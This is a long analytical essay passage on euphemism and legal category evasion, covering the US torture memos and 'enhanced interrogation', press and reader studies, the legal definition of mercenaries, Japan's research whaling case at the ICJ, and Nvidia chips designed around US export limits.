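The federal torture statute makes it a crime for an official outside the United States to commit an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on someone in custody. Offenders face up to 20 years in prison, and possibly execution if the victim dies. Congress passed the statute to carry out the UN Convention Against Torture, which allows no exceptions for war or emergency. The Convention also condemns "cruel, inhuman or degrading" treatment but does not require states to make it a crime. Interrogators therefore had much to gain if their methods counted as cruel treatment rather than torture.

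The White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, asked the Justice Department what the statute allowed. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, replied in a memo dated 1 August 2002, *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002). The office's head, Jay Bybee, signed the memo, and his deputy John Yoo drafted most of it.

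The lawyers began with dictionaries, which describe severe pain as pain that is hard to endure. They then found the same phrase, "severe pain", in federal statutes on health benefits. Under those statutes, a patient has a medical emergency if the symptoms, "including severe pain", would lead a sensible layperson to expect serious jeopardy to the patient's health, or serious damage to a bodily function or an organ, without immediate treatment. The lawyers concluded from this that severe pain must reach the level associated with "death, organ failure, or serious impairment of body functions".

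The conclusion does not follow. Under the health statutes, severe pain is a warning that something may be badly wrong, and there is no minimum for how much pain counts as severe. Pain can be severe even if its cause turns out to be harmless. The lawyers also raised the standard when they paraphrased it, changing "serious jeopardy" to health into death and "serious dysfunction" of an organ into organ failure. They admitted that the statutes dealt with "a substantially different subject" but called them helpful.

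The lawyers also narrowed the rest of the definition. They treated "pain or suffering" as a single idea, so in the legal sense a prisoner could not suffer severely without severe pain. For mental suffering, the statute requires "prolonged mental harm" from one of four causes, such as a threat of imminent death. The lawyers decided the harm had to last for months or even years, as post-traumatic stress disorder can.

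The lawyers took their most extreme position on intent. They argued that an interrogator committed torture only if severe pain was his "precise objective", and that knowing his actions would cause it was not enough. If he honestly believed they would not, he had a defence, even if his belief was unreasonable. Almost any interrogator could say that his objective was information, not pain, although it is hard to call pain a side effect when he is using it to get an answer. The lawyers conceded that if an interrogator knew he would cause severe pain, a jury would probably infer that he intended to.

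In case the definition failed, the lawyers added two defences. Prosecuting an interrogator might unconstitutionally interfere with the president's powers as commander in chief, and necessity or self-defence might justify methods that broke the statute. In Cohen's terms, the lawyers used the first part of the memo to prepare an interpretive denial and these defences to prepare an implicatory one. *But we don't call it 'torture'!* (Birdsall, 2016) describes the administration moving from literal to interpretive to implicatory denial as evidence and criticism mounted. The lawyers had written down the interpretive and implicatory arguments before the public knew about the methods, though the public may have heard the arguments in the order Birdsall describes.

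### What the definition let through

On the same day, Bybee signed a second memo, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), in which he answered the CIA's questions about a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah. The agency wanted to begin what it called an "increased pressure phase". According to Birdsall, Bybee found that none of the proposed methods was torture.

Bybee (2002) accepted that waterboarding was a threat of imminent death, one of the four causes of prolonged mental harm listed in the statute, but reasoned that it was not torture unless the prisoner actually suffered such harm. He also reasoned that interrogators would not have the specific intent to cause severe physical pain. His approval relied partly on a prediction, because nobody can observe months of mental harm before an interrogation starts.

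The lawyers' arguments may have had some basis in existing law. Levi (2009), in *Interrogation's Law*, argues that the law on interrogation has always been vague, and that American officials had authorized all of these methods before 2001, with the possible exception of waterboarding. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights held that the combined use of hooding, wall-standing, noise, and deprivation of sleep, food and drink was inhuman and degrading but not torture. A lawyer could honestly have reached the same conclusion about some of the CIA's methods.

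Waterboarding is the hardest method to defend, because American tribunals had already tried cases involving it. *Torture at Times* (Desai, Pineda and colleagues, 2010) cites the 1902 court-martial of Major Edwin Glenn in the Philippines and the 1947 trial of Masatoshi Sawamura, a Japanese defendant. An American military commission sentenced Sawamura to 30 years' hard labour for crimes that included water torture of American prisoners. The government therefore fails the consistency test. It also does poorly on timing, because the CIA already held Abu Zubaydah and had a list of methods when the agency asked what torture meant.

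Governments used to keep such methods secret, so a written legal opinion about them is odd. Stampnitzky (2016), in *The lawyers' war*, argues that officials prepared a legal defence in advance because secrecy had become a less reliable protection. Human rights organizations collected and published evidence, and courts had begun to prosecute individual officials. Stampnitzky relies on memoirs by participants, who have an obvious interest in appearing careful about the law. But the explanation fits how the people protected by the memos used them. Gusterson (2014) quotes the CIA official Jose Rodriguez telling Fox News that "all of these techniques were approved by the lawyers".

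### A new definition and the same techniques

The first memo leaked to the press in June 2004, and the administration withdrew it that month. In a statement for the UN's day for victims of torture, President Bush said that "torture is wrong no matter where it occurs". The Office of Legal Counsel replaced the memo with *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004), which it wrote for publication and dated 30 December.

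On paper, the new memo was a considerable retreat. It opened by calling torture "abhorrent", rejected the comparison with organ failure, and accepted that severe physical suffering could be torture even without severe physical pain. It also removed the section on the president's powers, calling it unnecessary.

The office wrote in the memo's eighth footnote that it had reviewed its earlier advice on detainees and did not think the new standards would change any of its conclusions. The techniques Bybee had approved in secret therefore stayed approved under the definition that replaced his.

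This was not necessarily a contradiction. The approval of waterboarding depended heavily on the requirement of prolonged mental harm, which came from the statute. Bybee did not invent that requirement. The Senate had insisted on the same wording when it considered the Convention in 1990, long before the CIA's programme. The CIA could therefore still argue that waterboarding was legal without the organ-failure standard, which attracted most of the ridicule.

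The footnote is less convincing on physical suffering. Bybee's office had refused to consider suffering separately from pain, and the new memo said the statute required it. That change should have required another look at what each method did to a prisoner, but the footnote gives only the result. If the revised definition changed none of the outcomes, they probably didn't depend on the definition.

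### Doctors, psychologists and the look of a procedure

The legal definition also turned a moral question partly into one for health professionals. It set the threshold for torture somewhere near organ failure, which a doctor can watch for, or at lasting mental harm, which a psychologist can predict will not occur. Bybee's office cited the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis to explain what such mental harm might be.

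*The enhanced interrogator* (Balfe, 2025) calls the enhanced interrogation programme unique in using mental health professionals to design, carry out and monitor its work. Gusterson, an anthropologist, names the psychologists James Mitchell and John Bruce Jessen, whose company received $81 million to develop the techniques. Their doctorates made the methods look modern and scientific, and the methods left none of the burns or scars people associate with torture.

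Gusterson describes how doctors at the sessions let prisoners with broken feet sit down while shackled for hours in painful positions. They adjusted prisoners' diets so that vomiting during waterboarding would not permanently damage the esophagus, and they offered Tylenol for the pain. Some of these measures must have prevented injuries. The measures also helped everyone present believe they were taking part in a controlled procedure with a known safety limit. Balfe, who studied Mitchell's own accounts, doubts that health professionals can control abuses in such a setting.

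Professional bodies then had to decide which interrogations their members could attend. *"Enhanced" interrogation of detainees* reproduces two versions of a position statement by the American Psychiatric Association's Assembly. The first said that psychiatrists should not participate in the interrogation of anyone in custody. In November 2005 the Assembly changed this to "*coercive* interrogation", though the association's trustees still had to accept the change. The new wording left non-coercive interrogation permitted, so somebody would have to decide which sessions qualified. The Assembly did define coercion by listing acts such as threats, isolation, humiliation and sensory deprivation, which are harder to rename than "interrogation" as a whole.

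President Obama ended the programme in January 2009 with Executive Order 13491. FindLaw notes that his attorney general, Eric Holder, said at his confirmation hearing that waterboarding was torture. The programme's claim to be scientific lasted longer because the public had no results to judge it by. In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee released 525 pages of a report that Gallup puts at 6,000 pages. The Democratic majority wrote the report and concluded that American agents had committed acts tantamount to torture. It also found that the techniques had produced no actionable intelligence, according to The Conversation's *Americans are deeply divided about torture*.

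### Does a denial require a euphemism?

*Euphemism and Jus Cogens* (Sinha, 2021) argues that the term "enhanced interrogation" was not a public relations decision separate from the legal one, because the law left officials no real choice. The ban on torture is a *jus cogens* norm, a rule of international law that allows no exceptions. A state can plead special circumstances for breaking most other rules, but not this one, so it can deny liability only by denying that what it did was torture.

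Sinha argues that because "torture" is both the legal name of the offence and the accurate moral description of the conduct, a government that falsely rejects the legal name must also give a misleading moral description. Sinha adds that the replacement term tends to reverse the moral judgment, making inexcusable conduct appear lawful and even essential. This can influence public opinion and the junior officials who carry out the policy, whether or not anyone planned it.

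The vocabulary of the period gives the argument some support. Journalists and military personnel also used the phrase "torture lite". *The Myth of "Torture Lite"* (2009) points out that people usually use this phrase to distinguish one kind of torture from another, whereas they use "enhanced interrogation" to deny that the methods are torture. The administration insisted that it did not torture, so it could use only the second phrase.

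Still, Sinha's argument is narrower than it first seems. A government can falsely deny that anything happened, or say nothing, without using a euphemism. Bybee's office also prepared the argument that the president could override the statute, which doesn't require a softer word either. Even a government that chooses interpretive denial only has to avoid the word "torture". Officials could have said "harsh interrogation" or used a number. Sinha explains why they needed some other description, but not why they chose one that sounds like an improvement to a product.

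### What the newspapers did

Desai and colleagues, a group of Harvard students, measured how the press responded. They searched the four American newspapers with the highest daily circulation for "waterboarding" and older names for it, such as "water cure" and "water torture". The searches returned 14,589 results, including 668 relevant articles. The students recorded whether each article called the practice torture, or clearly implied that it was, in the newspaper's own voice.

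The results for news articles in the two papers with a long record were:

| News articles calling waterboarding torture or implying it | *New York Times* | *Los Angeles Times* |
|---|---|---|
| Before the CIA story | 44 of 54, or 81.5% (1931–1999) | 26 of 27, or 96.3% (1935–2001) |
| During the CIA story | 2 of 143, or 1.4% (2002–2008) | 3 of 63, or 4.8% (2006–2008) |
| Another country was responsible, all years | 28 of 33, or 84.8% | 21 of 23, or 91.3% |
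| The United States was responsible, all years | 16 of 208, or 7.7% | 9 of 79, or 11.4% |

The *Wall Street Journal* called it torture in one of 63 news articles from 2005 to 2008, and that article was about East Germany. *USA Today* did not call it torture in any of 18 articles.

Reporters may have changed their language after 2001, or they may always have avoided "torture" when Americans were responsible and then had more such stories to write. The older articles, in the lower half of the table, suggest that the second explanation accounts for much of the pattern. Between 1901 and 1925, when American soldiers' use of the "water cure" on Filipinos was in the news, the *New York Times* called it torture in 10 of 84 articles. Of the paper's 75 articles about American waterboarding outside the war on terror, 15 (20%) used the word or implied it, compared with one of 133 about the war on terror.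 So the paper had long been reluctant to use the word, and became more so after 2001.

The phrase "enhanced interrogation" cannot have caused all of the avoidance, since much of it happened a century earlier. The newspapers also chose their own adjectives rather than relying on the government's. When the *New York Times* used a milder description between 2004 and 2008, it chose "harsh" in 53 of 65 cases. The *Los Angeles Times* mostly used "harsh" or "coercive", and *USA Today* preferred "controversial".

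Editors said they avoided the word "torture" to stay neutral. Scott Kraft of the *Los Angeles Times* told WNYC Studios in 2007 that he was reluctant to use it because it had become "a politically charged word". On this view, a reporter who used it would be taking sides in the dispute being reported. But the US government could start that dispute whenever it liked. It only had to convince editors that the matter was disputed, without having to persuade them that waterboarding was not torture. Foreign governments could not do this to American newspapers as easily, which may be why the papers still called it torture when those governments used waterboarding.

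The *New York Times* called the study "misleading", according to Adweek's *NYT Fires Back Over Harvard Newspaper-Waterboarding Study*, and said that its opinion pages had often published writers who used the word "torture". The students' figures support this. Opinion pieces in the paper called waterboarding torture in 29 of 59 cases after 2002, almost the same proportion as before. The paper's editorials did so in 11 of 20 cases from 2005 to 2008. The *Wall Street Journal* was the exception, using the word in one of 38 opinion pieces.

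The counting rule also understates how often the newspapers printed the word "torture". An article that reported human rights groups calling waterboarding torture did not count, because the judgment was not the paper's own. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Neal Desai accepted that someone could read the results as newspapers moving a contested judgment to the opinion pages. Nearly half of the *New York Times* articles that used a milder word also quoted somebody who said "torture". Readers could still find the accusation, but as one side's opinion, whereas a reader in 1980 would have seen it stated as fact.

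### Experiments on readers

To find out how the words affected people, researchers have to give different people different words for the same thing, because newspaper counts cannot show this. *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) did so with 1,906 US residents. Participants read statements that described actions with either an agreeable or a disagreeable term, and they approved of the actions more when they read the agreeable one. One pair of terms was "enhanced interrogation" and "torture".

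*Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) describes studies that used paired wordings. In one pair, Emily worked at either a "meat processing plant" or a "slaughterhouse". In the first two studies, participants rated how far they agreed with the action and whether the statement was true, deceptive or strictly a lie. In the third, they judged the speaker's character. In the fourth, some participants also received a factual account of what had happened.

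Participants regarded both versions as largely truthful and judged speakers who used either kind of term to be much more moral and trustworthy than liars. This is an advantage over literal denial, because a photograph can discredit a government that says "we did not do it" but can't disprove the phrase "enhanced interrogation".

Detail about the action weakened the effect of the wording, though it did not remove it. The speakers in these studies were also strangers describing fictional events, so participants had no reason to suspect a motive. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023) reports later experiments on political language. People trusted speakers who used their own party's terms more than speakers who used neutral ones, and they saw speakers who used the other party's terms as untrustworthy and closed-minded. "Enhanced interrogation"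 was the Bush administration's phrase, so Americans who already distrusted the administration may have distrusted it more for using the phrase.

The psychologists Kimberly Rios and Dominik Mischkowski ran the most direct test (Ohio University, 2019). They gave people an article headlined either "Torture of Terrorism Suspects" or "Enhanced Interrogation of Terrorism Suspects", with the same description of the practices in both versions. They ran three experiments, with 293, 297 and 316 people, in the weeks after the Senate report came out in 2014. Two years later they ran two more, one with a nationally representative sample of 1,050 people and one with 1,223 people.

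In all five, people reacted more negatively when the practices were called "torture". They judged the practices to be more severe, felt more distress and more empathy for the prisoner, and were more willing to sign a petition against the practices. The word affected both liberals and conservatives. The difference was slightly larger among conservatives, according to the paper's abstract, which Ohio Forum reprints.

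The fifth experiment added two labels, "interrogation" and "harsh interrogation", which had much the same effect as "enhanced interrogation". The effect seems to have come from the absence of the word "torture", with very little contributed by "enhanced", the adjective critics found sinister. This supports Sinha's argument, because a government that denies torturing gets most of the benefit from the denial itself. It also makes the newspapers' choice more important than it looks, because an editor who rejected "enhanced" as propaganda and printed "harsh" instead probably left readers with about the same impression.

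It does not follow that the phrase persuaded most Americans. In October 2001, 53% told Gallup they would not be willing to let the government torture known terrorists who had details of future attacks. Majorities continued to oppose torture throughout the Bush presidency, including in polls that avoided the word "torture". A majority in favour appeared only about six months after Obama took office, when the programme was already over. If the official vocabulary had driven opinion, support should have peaked while officials were using it.

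The wording of the poll questions seems to have mattered at least as much. Tufts Now's *No, Torture Is Not OK* (2014) cites polls from 2004 to 2009 in which about 80% of Americans opposed interrogating people with waterboarding, electric shocks, sexual humiliation and beating. After the Senate report, several polls seemed to show a majority supporting the CIA's programme. *Are Americans really okay with torture?* questioned this and varied what its questions mentioned, including the 9/11 attacks, the Bush administration, the specific tactics and the consequences for American interests abroad. People expressed either slim support or substantial opposition, depending on the version.

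A label therefore influences people most when they don't know what it refers to. The CIA's programme began in secret, so for its first years the public had no other description to compare with the official one.

### Does the old stigma catch up?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that euphemisms wear out, a process he calls the "euphemism treadmill". According to the Cato Institute's summary of his account, people attach their feelings to the concept, so those feelings move to any new word for it, and speakers soon need another. If he is right, a government that renames a condemned activity escapes the stigma only for a while.

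Gusterson thought this was happening to "enhanced interrogation" in December 2014. By his account, more politicians and commentators were saying "torture", and the official phrase increasingly appeared in ironic quotation marks, which made the people who kept using it sound absurd. His observation is plausible, but he was campaigning against the phrase and did not count how often either term was used.

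The experiments give the idea less support than one might expect. Rios and Mischkowski began theirs in the same weeks, when the programme's details were all over the news, and "enhanced interrogation" still drew a milder response than "torture". It did so again two years later. The fifth experiment is especially hard to reconcile with Pinker's account. If the phrase had taken on the stigma of what it named, people should have reacted to it more negatively than to plain "interrogation", but the two had similar effects. Nobody ran the same test in 2004, so the gap between "torture" and "enhanced interrogation" may have been wider then, but it had not closed by the time of these experiments.

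There is better evidence that people went back to the word "torture". In the *Los Angeles Times*, the share of opinion pieces that called waterboarding torture rose from 4 of 15 in 2007 to 10 of 16 in 2008. In the *Wall Street Journal*, 18 of 40 news articles in 2008 quoted someone who called it that, far more than the year before. Holder used the word when senators questioned him in early 2009. People could return to it without "enhanced interrogation" becoming shameful. In 2025, Balfe still used that term without quotation marks as the ordinary name of the programme.

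## How have companies and research programmes stayed outside a condemned category?

The CIA could ask the government's own lawyers what "torture" meant. Companies usually have to accept an existing definition, and some design a contract or product to fall outside it. Private military companies did this with the word "mercenary", and the chip designer Nvidia with American export limits. Japan's research whaling is an intermediate case because a foundation ran the hunt under government permits.

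### Six conditions for a mercenary

In the early 1960s, colonial powers and business interests hired mostly Belgian, French and South African fighters to support the breakaway of Katanga, a resource-rich province of newly independent Congo. According to Krahmann (2012), in *From 'Mercenaries' to 'Private Security Contractors'*, many African leaders feared that such men would also fight against liberation movements in their own countries. Nigeria and other African states pressed for a rule, and in 1977 they got Article 47 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It denies a mercenary the right to be a combatant or a prisoner of war, so a state that captures him can prosecute him simply for having fought. The text, which the Red Cross committee reproduces in the ICRC casebook, sets six conditions, and a mercenary has to meet all of them:

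- Someone recruited him specially to fight in an armed conflict.
- He does in fact take a direct part in the hostilities.
- He fights essentially for private gain, and a party to the conflict has promised him substantially more than it pays its own soldiers of similar rank and function.
- He does not hold the nationality of any party to the conflict or live in territory that one of them controls.
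- He is not a member of the armed forces of a party to the conflict.
- No outside state has sent him on official duty as a member of its own forces.

A contractor who fails any one of the six conditions is not a mercenary. In 1997 Sandline International, a military company registered in the Bahamas, agreed to fight separatists for the government of Papua New Guinea. The contract, which the government soon abandoned, gave Sandline's employees the title of "special constables". That would have made them members of the country's own forces, so they would have failed the fifth condition. The title may have had other uses, such as giving foreigners authority to carry weapons, but the employees would have done the same job without it.

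Nationality can have the same effect without any drafting. During the occupation of Iraq, an American guard working for the US company Blackwater failed the fourth condition because the United States was a party to the conflict. A Chilean colleague met that condition, but his contract hired him to provide security, not to fight, so he could argue that he failed the first. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the article also applies only to international armed conflicts, which leaves out civil wars. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, concludes that the definition excludes almost every public example of modern mercenaries.

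The condition about private gain caused the most trouble. The drafters wanted to separate mercenaries from foreign volunteers who fought for liberation movements. Both usually received pay, so only motive distinguished them, and motive is very hard to prove in court. Krahmann repeats a well-known joke about how easily a mercenary can escape this definition.

Percy (2007), in *Mercenaries*, argues that this weak definition came from a strong norm against mercenaries, rather than from indifference or a wish for a loophole. States objected to mercenaries because they fought for money and outside the control of any state, and the drafters wrote those objections into the law. The drafters then added conditions so that it would apply only to mercenaries. In Percy's account, the law's flaws were side effects of the drafters' attempts to solve problems.

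*Challenging the Strength of the Anti-Mercenary Norm* (2018) disputes Percy's premise that the norm is strong. It finds "broad indifference" to mercenaries among policymakers during the Napoleonic Wars, the Crimean War and the wars of decolonization, and concludes that the norm often gives way to national interest. This is a serious objection, but it weakens Percy's account of the drafting less, because a minority of determined states could have written their objection to greed into the text while the others went along. On either view, the companies did not create the gap, so their use of it is better evidence of evasion than its existence.

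### How mercenaries became contractors

Sandline and a South African company, Executive Outcomes, fought openly in African civil wars in the 1990s. Observers did not know what to call them, because they fought for profit but were legally registered businesses. The term "private military company", or PMC, stuck. ICIJ's *Marketing the new 'Dogs of War'* reports that nobody used the abbreviation in this sense in English before late 1995, and that it greatly improved the image of private soldiers without changing much about what they did.

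The companies argued that their work was legal because governments had hired them and they were properly incorporated. According to Krahmann, the UN's special rapporteur on mercenaries, Enrique Bernales Ballesteros, resisted at first. In 1994 he classed the employees of Executive Outcomes as mercenaries, and in 1996 he suggested that the company itself had committed an offence by recruiting them. But he soon conceded that "gaps and loopholes" kept its activities out of the strict definition, and by 2000 he was writing of a "right to work in the area of security". In 2005 his successor signed a joint statement with industry representatives that called "mercenary" a "derogatory term" and "completely unacceptable" for legitimate companies. The UN soon replaced her with a working group, which criticized the companies' conduct but used the industry's preferred name from the start. The treaty it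 drafted in 2010 to regulate the companies does not contain the word "mercenary".

The change came just as the old definition was becoming easier to apply. Private guards in Iraq could earn up to $200,000 a year, while an American special forces soldier typically earned about $50,000 in base pay, and few of the guards could claim to be fighting for anyone's liberation. Krahmann shows that the Red Cross committee then put less weight on profit and more on whether the fighters answered to a responsible command, a test most companies could claim to meet. Krahmann studied documents, so the work cannot show that industry pressure caused the shift. Blackwater did work on its image, however. The UN working group described an advertisement in the industry's journal that showed someone feeding a malnourished baby and praised the company's "selfless commitment and compassion".

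Petersohn argues in *The Anti-mercenary norm and the Market for Combat Force* that the type of work mattered more to governments than the new name or the corporate form. On this account, governments treated anyone who sold offensive combat as a mercenary, whether or not he worked for a company, and accepted anyone who only guarded people and places, even in a war zone. This explains why Executive Outcomes and Sandline both closed within a few years despite being registered companies, while the guarding business grew. But calling guard work "defensive" understates how much fighting it could involve. Krahmann describes guards on Afghan supply convoys who regularly fought groups of up to 200 Taliban supporters, and Blackwater employees who defended the occupation authority's offices in Iraq for hours.

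States then regulated the new category mainly through codes. The non-binding Montreux Document of 2008 sets out existing legal duties and good practice for states that hire such companies, and a separate international code of conduct covers the companies themselves. More than 50 states have joined the Montreux Document, including the United States and Britain. The 1989 UN convention that makes mercenary activity a crime had 36 members in 2020, none of which, according to Petersohn, has a significant private military industry. *Mercenarism 2.0* (2008) defends regulation by arguing that states could easily evade a ban on contractors under the mercenary treaties, and that market forces were already pushing the companies toward better behaviour. Critics reply that codes make armed companies look normal. Percy, in *Regulating the private security industry*, adds that regulators keep responding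 to the previous form of private force.

That criticism looks fair, because companies that sell combat came back. Petersohn identifies eleven combat contracts between 2013 and 2019, including those of Russia's Wagner Group in Syria, Ukraine, Libya and Mozambique. In Nigeria, about 100 contractors from a company called STTEP fought the Islamist group Boko Haram, flew air support and took part in night raids. President Goodluck Jonathan called them "technicians" who did maintenance and training. Other governments did not object. Petersohn suggests they had reason to stay quiet, because punishing Nigeria would have hurt their own interests and few people were paying attention. A search of news reports found 17 on STTEP in Nigeria, compared with 465 on Blackwater, whose guards had killed 17 civilians in a Baghdad square in 2007. The silence fits this explanation, but officials may also not have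 known about the contractors or may have had more urgent business with Nigeria.

### Whaling "for purposes of scientific research"

Japan openly claimed that its second Antarctic whaling programme, JARPA II, was scientific research and therefore exempt from the moratorium on commercial whaling. Article VIII of the whaling convention lets a government permit the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research" on whatever conditions it "thinks fit", and whalers may then process and sell the meat. Australia took Japan to court over the programme in 2010.

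In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice accepted that a government may decide whether to grant a permit to kill whales. But it held that whether the killing is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The court asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

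The Court applied this test without judging the sincerity of Japanese officials or treating their private motives as decisive. An official who mainly wanted to continue whaling would not disqualify a sound programme, but his wish could not justify killing more whales than the research objectives required. The same applied to money from meat sales. On this approach, the official's statement that the aim was to continue whaling "in some form or another" would have made little difference to the outcome. The Court also declined to define science. Australia had proposed four criteria, including peer review, but the judges thought these described well-conceived research, not the meaning of the words in the treaty. They took Japan's research objectives as given and compared them with its catch numbers.

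| Species | Yearly target under JARPA II | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in 2005–06, about 450 in several later seasons, 170 in 2010–11, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50 | None |

Japan's previous programme had aimed for about 400 minke whales a year in its last decade. Its subjects and methods overlapped considerably with those of JARPA II, and Japan could not adequately explain why the target had doubled. JARPA II then missed its target of 850 by hundreds of whales a year. Japan said it could still get meaningful results from the smaller catches, which suggested that it had never needed 850. If it had needed them, it should have revised the programme, but it never did. By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to answer its questions. The Court found no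 evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. JARPA II killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced two peer-reviewed papers from them, neither of which related to the programme's objectives.

The judges concluded by twelve votes to four that JARPA II could "broadly be characterized as scientific research" but that its permits were not "for purposes of" research. This distinction is the most useful part of the judgment for other cases of evasion, because an activity can include real science and still be carried out on a larger scale than the science explains.

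The Court also held that the three whaling restrictions at issue covered all whaling except research and aboriginal subsistence hunting. Two of them mention only "commercial" whaling, so a narrower reading could in theory have let a state such as Japan avoid those two by inventing a third kind of whaling, neither commercial nor scientific.

*The ICJ Whaling Case* quotes a group of scientists who welcomed the court's approach in *Science* as "a model for separating scientific matters and the nonscientific agenda" in other disputes. Judge Owada dissented and traced the case to a disagreement over whether changes in attitudes to whales since 1946 should affect how courts read the convention.

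The test's fairness also limits it, because a government that asks for fewer whales and explains itself better may pass. The Court refused Australia's request for an order against all future permits that were not for research, saying that the duty already existed and Japan would presumably take account of the Court's reasoning. Payne (2014) points out in *Australia v. Japan* that the ruling also did not cover Japan's hunt in the North Pacific.

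Japan's next Antarctic plan set a catch of 333 minke whales a year. The fleet killed none there in the 2014–15 season and resumed the following season. In October 2015, shortly before the fleet sailed, Japan withdrew disputes about living marine resources from the Court's jurisdiction, so Australia could not easily get the Court to apply the same test to the new plan. In 2018 the whaling commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again, and Japan announced that it would leave. It gave up the Antarctic hunt. The day after its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, its ships began a hunt in Japanese waters that Japan called commercial.

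### Chips built to sit under an export limit

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, a rule that required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that met two thresholds. The first was a data transfer rate between chips of 600 gigabytes a second, according to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). The second was a processing performance score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 chip could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16). Its transfer rate was exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both thresholds.

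Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the transfer rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second. It later did the same to the newer H100 and sold it as the H800. Nvidia also slowed the H800 at high-precision scientific calculations, which matter little for training AI.

| Chip | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Processing performance | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
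| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | Free to export | Licence needed |
| H100 | 900 | About 15,800 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 400 | About 15,800 | Free to export | Licence needed |
| H20 | 900 | About 2,370 | Not yet on sale | Free to export |

There is a good case that this was ordinary compliance. Regulators publish a number so that companies know what they may sell. The bureau could have banned all chips useful for AI, but every exporter would then have had to guess which chips that meant. It chose the transfer rate because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and a chip with slower links is worse at this. Nvidia openly gave up some of the capability the bureau had singled out. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, describes the A800 and H800 simply as products that Nvidia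 developed to comply with the controls.

The objection is that the chips still did much of what the rule was meant to prevent. The H800's processors were as fast as the H100's for AI work, and engineers could partly make up for the slower links with better software. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which was released in December 2024 and rivalled leading American models. Cutting a chip's links to 400 gigabytes per second also makes no commercial sense except as a response to the rule, and Buzas treats that kind of conduct as evidence of evasion. But his definition also requires an intention to avoid the rule's purpose, and a company that takes the published limit as a full statement of that purpose has no such intention. Nvidia probably just wanted to keep selling in a large market. Any published numerical limit, including the compute thresholds legislators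 set for AI models, shows designers how far they can go without crossing it.

The bureau did not accuse Nvidia of a breach. In October 2023 it changed the metric, dropping the transfer rate and requiring a licence for any chip with a score of 4,800 or more. The FPS Review's *U.S. Blocks Export of Even More NVIDIA GPUs to China* reprints Nvidia's list of affected products, which includes the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. The simpler metric was harder to design around, but it covered products that few people had thought of as military technology.

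Officials also expected buyers to link many small chips to match one large one. The new rule therefore covered chips with scores as low as 1,600 if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. An A100 measures about 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04. If Nvidia had divided it into three equal chips, each would have scored 1,664 at the same density and still needed a licence. Four equal chips would have scored 1,248 each and needed no licence.

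Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370, just under the rule's separate threshold of 2,400 for chips of lower density. Since the transfer rate no longer counted, Nvidia raised it back to 900. The H20 was slow at training but very good at running finished models, because that depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. The metric ignored memory. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20, and a few months later said it would grant one.

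In January 2026 the bureau began to consider licences for a range of more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 and more memory, so it is considerably more capable than the H800, which the bureau had acted to stop in 2023. Exporters still need permission, and the rule limits how many chips they can send. A company that wants to sell such a chip to China now has to persuade officials to license it, and redesigning it to fall just under a limit is less important.

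### Who could change the rule

The export bureau took about a year to close the gap that the A800 and H800 used. It had written the rule itself, so it could change it without a treaty amendment or the consent of Nvidia or China. Nvidia responded with the H20, and the bureau had to act again. The bureau could also loosen the rule just as freely when American policy changed, so a metric that one agency controls can be repaired quickly but may not last if the agency's aims change.

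Opponents of research whaling had a much slower remedy. Japan began the hunt in 1987 and lost at the International Court of Justice in 2014. The members had adopted the moratorium by voting to amend a schedule attached to the convention, but the research exemption was in the main text, which such a vote could not change. Opponents therefore needed a court to interpret the exemption, and a country that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction could later narrow that acceptance. The judgment ended JARPA II, Japan's Antarctic research programme at the time. It probably contributed to the end of Antarctic whaling by forcing Japan to plan a smaller hunt that was harder to present as worthwhile, though weak demand for whale meat and the expense of sending a fleet so far must have mattered as well.

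Nobody had comparable power over the word "mercenary". In his last report, at the end of 2003, Ballesteros proposed a wider definition for the UN convention. It dropped the comparison with soldiers' pay and included some people hired to attack their own country. It also exempted only members of "regular" armed or police forces, so Sandline's special constables might not have been exempt. He wanted to stop military companies from hiring mercenaries or fighting in wars. States did not adopt his definition. It would not have had much effect without the support of the United States and Britain, which were by then relying on armed contractors in Iraq.

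## Does renaming weaken a taboo or confirm it?

Japan failed to persuade a court that its whaling was research and later left the whaling commission. The mercenary companies, by contrast, gained a new name that even the UN adopted. International relations scholars disagree about what such outcomes mean for the norms involved.

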